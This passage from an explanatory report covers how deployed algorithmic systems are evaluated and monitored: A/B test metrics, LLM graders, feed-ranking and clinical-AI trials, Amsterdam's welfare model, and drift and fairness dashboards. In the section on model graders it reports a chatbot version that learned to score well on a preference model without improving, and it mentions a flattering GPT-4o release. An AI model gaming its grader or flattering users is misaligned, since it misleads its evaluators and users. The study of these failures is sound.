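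AI answers have made clicks on search results, another familiar measure, less reliable. A user who reads the answer at the top of the page has no reason to click. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, had people label searches at Microsoft as successful or not. Of the searches that users abandoned without a click, 53.2% were successful. A team that counted every abandoned search as a failure would tend to reject a version that answered questions directly.

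Microsoft researchers built a replacement that predicts whether a search session succeeded. In 12 experiments, it agreed with the number of sessions per user in seven, disagreed in one and was inconclusive in four. Across about 4,000 experiments, it was roughly 2.5 times as sensitive, so each test needed fewer users. But its balanced accuracy for sessions (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) is only 68%, where guessing would give 50%. That may be good enough for comparing averages if the new version being tested doesn't change which mistakes the predictor makes.

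The remedy for a bad proxy is to compare it regularly with human judgments and long-term outcomes, which takes time and money. A larger sample or a longer test of the same measure will not reveal the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after favourable A/B test results.

### Testing whether a change is fair

An operator can calculate the effect of a change separately for women, older people or speakers of Hindi. Random assignment makes each comparison valid if users belonged to the group before the test. But the groups often have too few users, as the table above shows. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, as testing many positions did in the pymetrics audit, so the operator should name the important groups in advance and use a stricter threshold for statistical significance.

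Operators often wrongly conclude that a change helps men more than women because the test found a statistically significant benefit only for men. The women's group may be smaller, which makes the same benefit harder to detect. The operator has to test the difference between the two effects directly. Even then, the test can't detect unfairness that both versions share.

Operators often don't know their users' sex or race. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe a method that LinkedIn used to get around this. It measures whether a change makes use of the site more unequal between individuals, whoever they are. It uses the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure inequality of income:

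index = 1 − (average of *x*^(1−*ε*))^(1/(1−*ε*)) / average of *x*

Here *x* could be one user's number of visits, and *ε* expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. If every user makes five visits, the index is zero. Suppose a new version leads half the users to make nine visits and the other half one. The average is still five, so an ordinary A/B test shows no effect. With *ε* = 0.5, the average square root is 2, and the index rises to 1 − 2²/5 = 0.2. Someone with this *ε* would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest spread equally. LinkedIn set *ε* by asking people about trade-offs like this, such as how many visits they would sacrifice to reduce the more active half's share from 95% to 70%.

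The analysts calculate the index for each version and divide the difference by its standard error, as with any other measure. They also estimate the effect on the whole site. If a test includes only active members and helps the less active among them, inequality falls within the test but may rise across the site, because the least active members gained nothing.

LinkedIn applied this method to thousands of experiments and each month talked to the teams responsible for those with the largest effects. Many changes that were neutral on average still affected some users. In one case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but increased inequality, and LinkedIn cancelled it. Faster pages helped the least active members most, and quick notifications about new jobs particularly helped people with few connections. For confidentiality, the paper multiplies the published figures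 by a random number, so only their direction is informative.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to tests for particular groups. It can't replace those tests, because the index doesn't reflect who is at the top and who is at the bottom. If a change shifts visits from very active women to less active men, the index improves. The index also counts more use as better, which is more plausible for job applications than for time spent scrolling.

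### Consent

People in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one. Telling them could change their behaviour, and letting them opt out could leave a group that differs from other users. Most tests are about small things such as page layout, but some have caused outrage. In 2012 Facebook reduced how many positive or negative posts almost 700,000 users saw, to find out whether emotions spread. The dating site OkCupid told some badly matched users that they were a good match.

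Kohavi and Longbotham suggest judging whether an experiment is acceptable by asking whether the company could make the change for everybody without an experiment, and whether a newspaper report about the experiment would be embarrassing. They argue that launching a change without a control group is also an experiment, but a worse one. This argument is good when the company doesn't know which version is better, but weaker when it already suspects harm or has low standards for what it would launch.

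Researchers disagree about whether the public dislikes experiments as such. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people object to comparing two policies even if they would accept either one alone. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst version. They found a statistical problem in the Meyer team's analysis, and correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. If they are right, a company should ask whether each version would be acceptable on its own. When an experiment involves loans or medical advice, an apology afterwards may not repair the harm to people who got the worse version.

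### Language models and graders that are models

Before an A/B test, chatbot developers often have another language model grade the new version's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes how Meta tests its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People and models first check a new version offline, then Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic for each version. The main measures are how many people use the characters (breadth) and how much those people use them (depth).

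In one case the offline and online results disagreed. On users' prompts, a model trained to predict people's preferences rated version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Developers had trained version 12 to score well on that same preference model, and it had learned to do so without getting more engaging. An earlier warning sign was that it won only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. The team now treats a score above 65% as suspicious.

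Depth can also mislead, because it leaves out people who didn't use the characters at all. If a better version attracts many casual users, depth can fall even though nobody uses the characters less. Neither measure shows whether the extra conversations were good for anyone.

A grader can mislead even without such training if it treats the two versions differently. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through an example. Suppose the old version gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The grader passes 90% of the old version's good answers and 5% of its bad ones, so the old version scores

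0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%.

The grader doesn't quite like the new version's style and passes only 87% of its good answers. The new version scores

0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25. Grading more answers makes this figure more precise but doesn't correct it. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from *both* versions and correct for the difference, which brings back some of the cost that the grader was supposed to save. The same problem arises when a model grades live conversations during an A/B test. For instance, the design tool's operator used a model to count how often users asked for corrections, without checking its labels against people's.

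Some companies hope to replace A/B tests with grades from a model. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that they need to check whether past changes that raised the grade also improved what users did, because agreement between the model and human graders isn't enough. Using 183 tests of headlines from the website Upworthy, he found that changes in a model's grades explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The model graded how clear the headlines were rather than how tempting, so a better-matched grader might do much better. But in his hypothetical example of a support chatbot, where grades explain 60% of the variation, 80% of changes would still need an A/B test if the company accepts a 10% risk of error for each decision. The company would also have to test a random sample of the changes it was ready to launch on grades alone, to detect whether the grades had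 stopped predicting the effects on users.

Other researchers use language models to imitate the users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used Upworthy's data and found that the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. Calibrating them with human responses closed the gap, so the method still needs human data. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a reason to distrust products that claim to predict the winner of an A/B test. In published collections of tests, the changed page usually won, so a model that always picks the changed page is right about 75–85% of the time, but the operator learns nothing from its predictions.

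## What controlled comparisons on live systems have found

Companies run thousands of A/B tests and publish few, so the public evidence comes from a small number of studies. Each compared two versions of a live system, or compared a system with people working without it.

| System | Period | Comparison | Size | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter feed | April–August 2020 | Ranked and chronological feeds | About 58 million accounts | Yes, by user |
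| Twitter feed | February 2023 | Both feeds of the same user | 806 users | No |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds | September–December 2020 | Ranked and chronological feeds | Over 20,000 users on each platform | Yes, by user |
| X feed | Summer 2023 | Ranked and chronological feeds | 4,965 users | Yes, by user |
| AI assistant at Penda Health, Kenya | January–April 2025 | Clinicians with and without it | Nearly 40,000 visits | Yes, by clinician |
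| The same assistant | April–July 2025 | Clinicians with and without it | 9,691 patients | Yes, by clinician |
| AI advice at two Nigerian clinics | January–May 2025 | A health worker's plan before and after the advice | 660 visits | No |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | June–August 2023 | The model and caseworkers' earlier decisions | All new applications | No |

### Twitter's control group

In 2016, Twitter began to rank the posts in users' home feeds with machine learning. It left a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed as a control group. That feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. If someone sees mostly conservative posts, Twitter can't tell from logs alone whether the software favours such posts or the person simply follows conservatives. But because the groups were chosen at random, a clear difference between them comes from the ranking.

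Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the control group, which had the chronological feed, with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. The two groups had 11.6 million and 46.5 million people, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. The researchers were Twitter employees and consultants, so this was an internal audit. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. A party whose posts reached 10% of users with the ranked feed and 5% of users with the chronological feed would have an amplification of 100%.

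In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The largest gaps were in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany there was no significant difference. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

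The ranking gave right-wing parties a bigger boost in total audience, but when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may reach the same people. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 people with no overlap, so each party reaches 200. The ranked feed doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians still reach different people, its total audience grows to 400. If the other party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, its total audience stays at 200.

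The experiment also doesn't show why the ranking had this effect. Right-wing posts may draw more replies, for example, and the software may respond to that. The control group was not fully isolated, because its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking over the years, so the results describe the software as it was in 2020.

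### Two feeds for the same person

Outsiders can make a similar comparison without a company's help. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, who installed a browser extension. The extension saved the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

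Comparing two feeds of the same person at the same moment removes the effect of differences between people, as a randomised experiment does, but with far fewer people. This was not a randomised experiment, because nobody assigned these users to a feed.

Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological posts typically differ), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked. An auditor using invented accounts could have measured the anger, but not what real users wanted to see.

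The researchers also built a feed from the posts each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's own views. All of these ratings are immediate reactions to single posts, so they don't show whether seeing such posts for months changes anyone's opinions.

### The Facebook experiment and the changes during it

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to compare chronological and ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and left a control group on the normal ranked one.

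People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly in three months.

These results suggested that Facebook's ranking protects users from untrustworthy content. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranking during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected their control group's feed.

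In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news article views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March.

Suppose 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, and therefore 5.9% in the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 5.9 / 0.76 = 7.8% without them. That is still 22% lower than in the chronological feed, so on this rough estimate the changes account for about half the effect. Their true share could be smaller, because the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election, or larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the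 drop. The 24% figure and the comparison between feeds also use different definitions of "untrustworthy".

Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair answer to the objection that Facebook could have used other software, but readers also needed to know that the software changed halfway through the experiment. Because people were randomly assigned, the comparison is still valid for the two feeds they got that autumn, but it doesn't show how Facebook's ordinary ranking compares with a chronological feed. Meta has not disclosed when it made most of the changes or what each did.

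### Switching the ranking on instead of off

The finding about opinions has a different weakness. The experiment tested the effect of leaving a ranked feed that people may have used for years, and the ranking may already have influenced their opinions by then.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's involvement. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of these users had been on the chronological feed before, so the experiment tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

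Switching the ranking on made people more conservative on current issues. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. When the ranking was switched off, the index rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04. That range excludes a shift of about 0.12 the other way, so a small sample doesn't explain why the effect failed to reverse. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

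Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason. Users who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. Facebook's chronological feed, too, may have kept showing people accounts they had found through the ranking. This would also affect the comparison by Milli and colleagues, because its chronological feeds came from accounts that users may have found the same way.

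But people had chosen their original feed, and those who prefer a chronological feed may be easier or harder to persuade for reasons the researchers didn't measure. About 15% of participants also said they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time. X's ranking promoted conservative posts in particular that summer, so the result may not apply to other platforms or to X today.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

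Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult software used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the clinician wrote it, and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the software to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the software.

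| Type of error | Reduction with the software | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

In March and April 2025, the software prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57% to 49%. In the month before, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not significant. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the software and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the coaching, and a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller effect.

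The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the results less precise but shouldn't favour either group. A more serious concern is that the physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the software wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

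Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

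### Later trials with patients

A second trial at Penda focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the software. They followed patients for 14 days, and experts decided whose treatment had failed.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this result is not significant either. The two estimates probably point in opposite directions because the groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Pooled hiring records can mislead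 in the same way. Random assignment usually prevents such an imbalance, but it is less reliable with 103 clinicians than with thousands of patients.

A large benefit is unlikely, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays. The records improved again, and expert reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. But there was no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

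*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why records might improve more than care does. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a treatment plan and revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Because each patient had a plan from before the advice and one from after it, the researchers did not assign anyone to work without the advice.

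Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more such tests for the other two conditions. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

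The health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so the advice might help more with simpler cases. But the study gives good reason to treat errors found in notes as a proxy measure, because an auditor with only the clinics' records would probably have concluded that the advice improved care.

Penda's clinics belong to a private urban network that already checked its clinicians' work, so the software may have had less to correct there than in a public or rural clinic. Agweyu and colleagues also call their result a "temporal benchmark". Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better, but any benefit would still depend on clinicians acting on good advice and ignoring bad advice.

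### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model that would treat welfare applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did. The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including sex or ethnic background, to select applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's code and results. The city ran the journalists' tests itself for privacy reasons and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

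The city trained Smart Check on past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city calculated the share of all applicants whom the model had wrongly flagged and compared it with the equivalent figure for caseworkers' decisions.

The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch people more often than people of other nationalities. By another measure, the model was worse for Dutch citizens, since 39.6% of its flags for them were wrong, compared with 33.3% for other applicants.

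To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications that had deserved investigation counted for more if they came from people with a Western nationality and for less if they came from others. For applications that had not deserved it, the city did the reverse. On the stored applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than an employee at selecting which applications to investigate.

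From June to August 2023, the model screened all new applications in a live pilot. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number mostly rose. The share that found a problem hardly changed from the caseworkers' earlier results. In November 2023, the city announced it would end the project.

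The pilot can't show why the bias reversed. The correction may have gone too far, or the applicants that summer may have differed from earlier ones. Some of the change could also be due to chance, since Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence intervals for the differences. The excess of investigations probably arose because the model's cut-off was too low for ordinary applications. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

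Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could not compare the two on the same summer's applications. It could have randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, then had investigators check the flagged cases without knowing which had flagged them. Investigators would also have had to check some unflagged applications to find out what each method missed. Even without that comparison, the city had good reason to stop using the model. More people were being flagged for investigations, in which investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes, but the investigators were not finding problems at a clearly higher rate.

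## How a monitoring dashboard turns logs into alarms

Amsterdam's live pilot lasted three months, and most A/B tests end sooner. A dashboard runs for as long as the system does, so it can reveal changes that nobody planned. Turning the system's logged decisions into alarms involves several choices, and a poor choice on any of them can hide a fault or produce a false alarm.

### One loan application, from log to alarm

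On 3 March, someone applies to the bank for a loan. The model estimates a 12% chance of default, which is below the bank's cut-off of 20%, so the bank approves the loan. Its software adds a row to a log, recording the application number, time, model version, inputs, score and decision. The row should contain the inputs as the model received them. If the bank keeps only the customer's form, its engineers may not discover that a later step turned a yearly income into a monthly one.

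Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. In the systems they reviewed, software does most of the detecting, while people do most of the setup and nearly all of the explaining.

| Stage | At the bank | Mostly done by |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose measures, a reference period and thresholds | People |
| Observe | Record each application and decision | Software that people set up |
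| Detect | Compare this week's figures with the reference | Software |
| Notify | Send an alarm or update a chart | Software, but someone has to look at the chart |
| Analyse | Find out why approvals fell | People |
| Respond | Repair the data, restore the old model or retrain it | Both |

The row from 3 March is still incomplete because nobody knows yet whether the customer will repay. If the bank defines default as three missed payments within a year, it can fill in the outcome the following March, using a program that matches the application number with the repayment records. Some matches fail, for instance when a customer refinances under a new number, so the bank should also chart the share of loans it matched.

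Recent loans look better than old ones because they have had less time to default. Suppose 1% of borrowers default within three months and 6% within a year. A chart of defaults so far would show 6% for loans made a year ago and 1% for loans made three months ago, even if the newer loans were no safer. To see whether its loans have improved, the bank has to compare them at the same age.

The bank also has to choose a time window. The model normally flags 30% of the 150 applications received each day, so the daily share has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for the weekly share. The daily chart is good enough to catch a broken data feed, but a rise from 30% to 35% will stand out only on the weekly chart.

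The choice of reference period matters just as much. Suppose students make up 10% of applicants in January, and their share rises by two points a month to 34% a year later. A dashboard that compares each month with the previous one will show only small changes, while one that uses the first January as a fixed reference will show a large one. But a fixed reference becomes outdated, and it may set off an alarm every December because people borrow differently before Christmas. A bank can use both references and also compare each December with the previous December.

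An alarm has to reach someone who is allowed to act on it. The bank might let the engineer on duty repair a data feed or send all applications to loan officers, but let only its risk managers change the cut-off. The right response also depends on the cause. Restoring last year's model won't help if the applicants have changed, and automatic retraining can make a data fault permanent by fitting the new model to wrong incomes.

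### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to express a change in a distribution as one number. An analyst sorts applicants into bins, for example by income, and calculates

PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

The expected shares come from the reference period and the actual shares from the current window. Suppose half of the applicants in the reference period earned less than €30,000, and this week 60% do. The index is

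0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) + (−0.10) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

Analysts customarily treat an index value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. This shift therefore doesn't raise an alarm, and the split would have to reach about 66/34 to cross 0.1. If a supplier switched from yearly to monthly incomes and 99% of applicants fell into the lower bin, the index would be 2.25.

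No term in the sum can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel out a fall in another. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so analysts usually merge small bins or add a tiny amount to each share. Analysts can also miss changes within a bin, such as a fall in applicants' incomes from €25,000 to €5,000.

The usual thresholds do not adjust for the number of applications. If nothing has changed and the reference period is large, random variation alone produces an average index of about (number of bins − 1) / (number of applications). With ten equal bins and 100 applications, the average is 0.09, and the index will exceed 0.1 on roughly one day in three.

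A significance test has the opposite problem, because with enough data it detects changes too small to matter. With 10,000 applications, a rise in the lower bin from 50% to 51.5% is three standard errors from the reference, but the index is only 0.0009. It makes sense to require both a significant result and a change of some minimum size.

### When drift and accuracy disagree

Even a large and certain change in inputs may do no harm. Suppose the model is right about 80% of students and 80% of everyone else. If the share of students rises from 10% to 40%, the index is 0.54, more than twice the threshold for a large change, but the model is still right about 80% of all applicants.

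Accuracy can also fall without any drift in the inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the model was right 80% of the time, and 50 of the 700 people it didn't flag would default. If a local factory closes, 150 of those 700 might default instead of 50. The applications look the same and the model flags the same people, so the index is zero for both inputs and predictions. But accuracy has fallen to 70%, and the bank will find out only when borrowers miss payments.

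Charting each input separately can also miss a change in how the inputs are related. If half the applicants are young and half have high incomes, neither chart will change when the high incomes shift from the older applicants to the younger ones. A model trained on the old pattern may do badly on the new one.

Operators mostly measure what is easy to measure. Input drift is among the things most often monitored in the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, although it doesn't necessarily make a model wrong. Only two of the sources monitor concept drift, which does make a model wrong.

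### Adding up small excesses

An alarm that judges each week separately can miss a small problem that lasts for months. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an old method from factory quality control that adds up the excess from week to week:

new sum = old sum + this week's value − standard − slack.

If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. The slack, a small allowance, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a limit.

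Narla used this method to monitor the gap between groups' selection rates, with a standard of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and a limit of 0.10. The table applies these settings to invented figures for the bank's approvals of men and women.

| Week | Gap | Change to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.04 |
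| 5 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.13 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.13 | +0.02 | 0.11 (alarm) |

A weekly alarm set at 0.15 would never have gone off during this period. The CUSUM also detects large problems quickly. A gap of 0.30 would set it off in the first week. With these settings, however, a steady gap of 0.11 will never set it off. A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

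Narla tested the monitor on the 21 models whose cut-offs the same study had adjusted by group. A simulated shift then undid 60% of the change the adjustment had made. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged another five during the shift and never flagged the remaining seven, most of which had small gaps throughout.

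The nine early alarms are the more useful result. One was for a model whose gap had shrunk from 0.29 to 0.19, which someone comparing only the gaps before and after would have recorded as an improvement. The test provides less evidence about detecting real drift, because Narla chose the size and shape of the shift and the five models flagged during it all used the same law-school data.

### Two false alarms a day

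A bank that charts 40 inputs for each of five regions has 200 charts. If each chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the bank should expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If there is also one real fault a month and the dashboard catches every one, only 12 of the year's 742 alarms, fewer than 2%, are real. Staff will reasonably stop investigating alarms, a problem Naveed and colleagues call alert fatigue.

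The bank could lower the chance of a false alarm per chart to 0.005%, which would bring false alarms down to about four a year, but it would miss smaller faults. It could instead require two bad days in a row. This would delay each real alarm by a day and, if the days were independent, reduce false alarms to about seven a year. The actual number would be higher because the days are rarely independent. For example, an advertising campaign that brings in unusual applicants on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday too.

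If the income feed breaks, every chart that uses income may set off an alarm at once, and the engineer needs one message about the feed instead of 40 about its effects. A bank can also reserve immediate alarms for changes that affect customers, such as a jump in refusals, and put the rest in a weekly report.

### Charts for subgroups

To monitor fairness, the bank charts approvals, errors and defaults separately for each group. This creates more charts, each covering fewer people, so false alarms become more common.

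If a chart shows only the size of a gap and not its direction, chance tends to inflate the gap, as noise inflated Meta's variance. Suppose the bank approves half of its applicants and treats men and women alike. If 30 men and 30 women apply each week, the weekly gap will still average about 0.10. A CUSUM with Narla's settings would usually raise a false alarm within two months.

Very small groups can dominate a measure that compares the best-off group with the worst-off. In the COMPAS data that Narla used, the test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model had the largest possible gap in error rates, 1.0, but leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.30. A dashboard can combine several months of data for such groups. Leaving them out makes the chart steadier, but then nobody is checking how the model treats them.

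The bank should also chart each group's rate, because a chart of the gap alone can make a bad adjustment look like a success. On records from Lending Club, an online lender, one of Narla's models originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, while only 20% had defaulted.

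Often the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group. If it relies on customers who volunteer the information, the gap can change because different people have started to answer, so it should also chart the share of customers whose group is unknown. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widens an exception that lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk AI systems, and now also covers organisations that use those systems and providers and users of other AI. It applies only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and it doesn't oblige customers to answer.

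### Four ways to monitor fairness

According to Narla, Amazon's monitoring service SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and raises an alarm if the confidence interval falls entirely outside an allowed range. Suppose the range is −0.10 to 0.10, and in one week the bank approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The gap is 0.20, but its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33 and overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alarm. With 1,000 of each and the same approval rates, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.24 and the alarm goes off. This approach prevents many false alarms, but a bank with few applicants could have a serious gap every week without triggering an alarm, because the service doesn't add up the weeks as a CUSUM would.

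*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update a confidence interval after every decision, usually in less than a millisecond. The interval can be "pointwise", with, for example, a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, or "uniform", with a 95% chance of being right at all moments, including future ones. A dashboard needs the uniform kind if staff look at it every day and act on the first bad result, for the same reason that a team that keeps checking an A/B test needs a sequential method. The uniform interval is wider. By the paper's formulas, with 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin for the approval gap is 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the pointwise interval.

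These figures assume that the monitor can observe everything relevant. In another experiment, the monitor had access to each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. It relied on a cautious assumption about how long past events might affect later ones, and would have needed about a trillion observations, far more than any bank has applicants, to reduce the margin for the approval gap to 0.1. Henzinger and colleagues expect that better estimates of how long these effects last would improve accuracy substantially.

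The method also assumes that the underlying probabilities stay the same, which is a serious limitation for a tool meant to monitor a changing system. If a bank makes 100,000 decisions with no gap and then 5,000 with a gap of 0.20, the average gap over the whole history is only about 0.01.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that makes such monitors easier to write and read. A user can write a rule in one line, such as one that raises an alarm if the approval rates of two groups differ by more than a set amount. The rule can cover the full history or a moving window. When data are scarce, the user can add a prior, which is a starting estimate with a chosen weight. If the bank has refused all three applicants from a small group, a prior of 50% with the weight of 20 applicants would make the group's estimated approval rate 10 / 23, or 43%, instead of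 zero. This avoids alarms based on only three people, but a high weight will also delay an alarm about real discrimination.

The tool draws live charts with a dashed line for the threshold and red bars where the data break the rule. People other than the operator can use it. Baumeister and colleagues connected it to the EU's public database of content moderation decisions and examined Google's app store in December 2025. Software alone decided more than 90% of cases in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. The obvious explanation is that German-speaking moderators have weekends off, but the data can't confirm this or show whether the automated decisions were worse.

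| Monitor | Data behind each result | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
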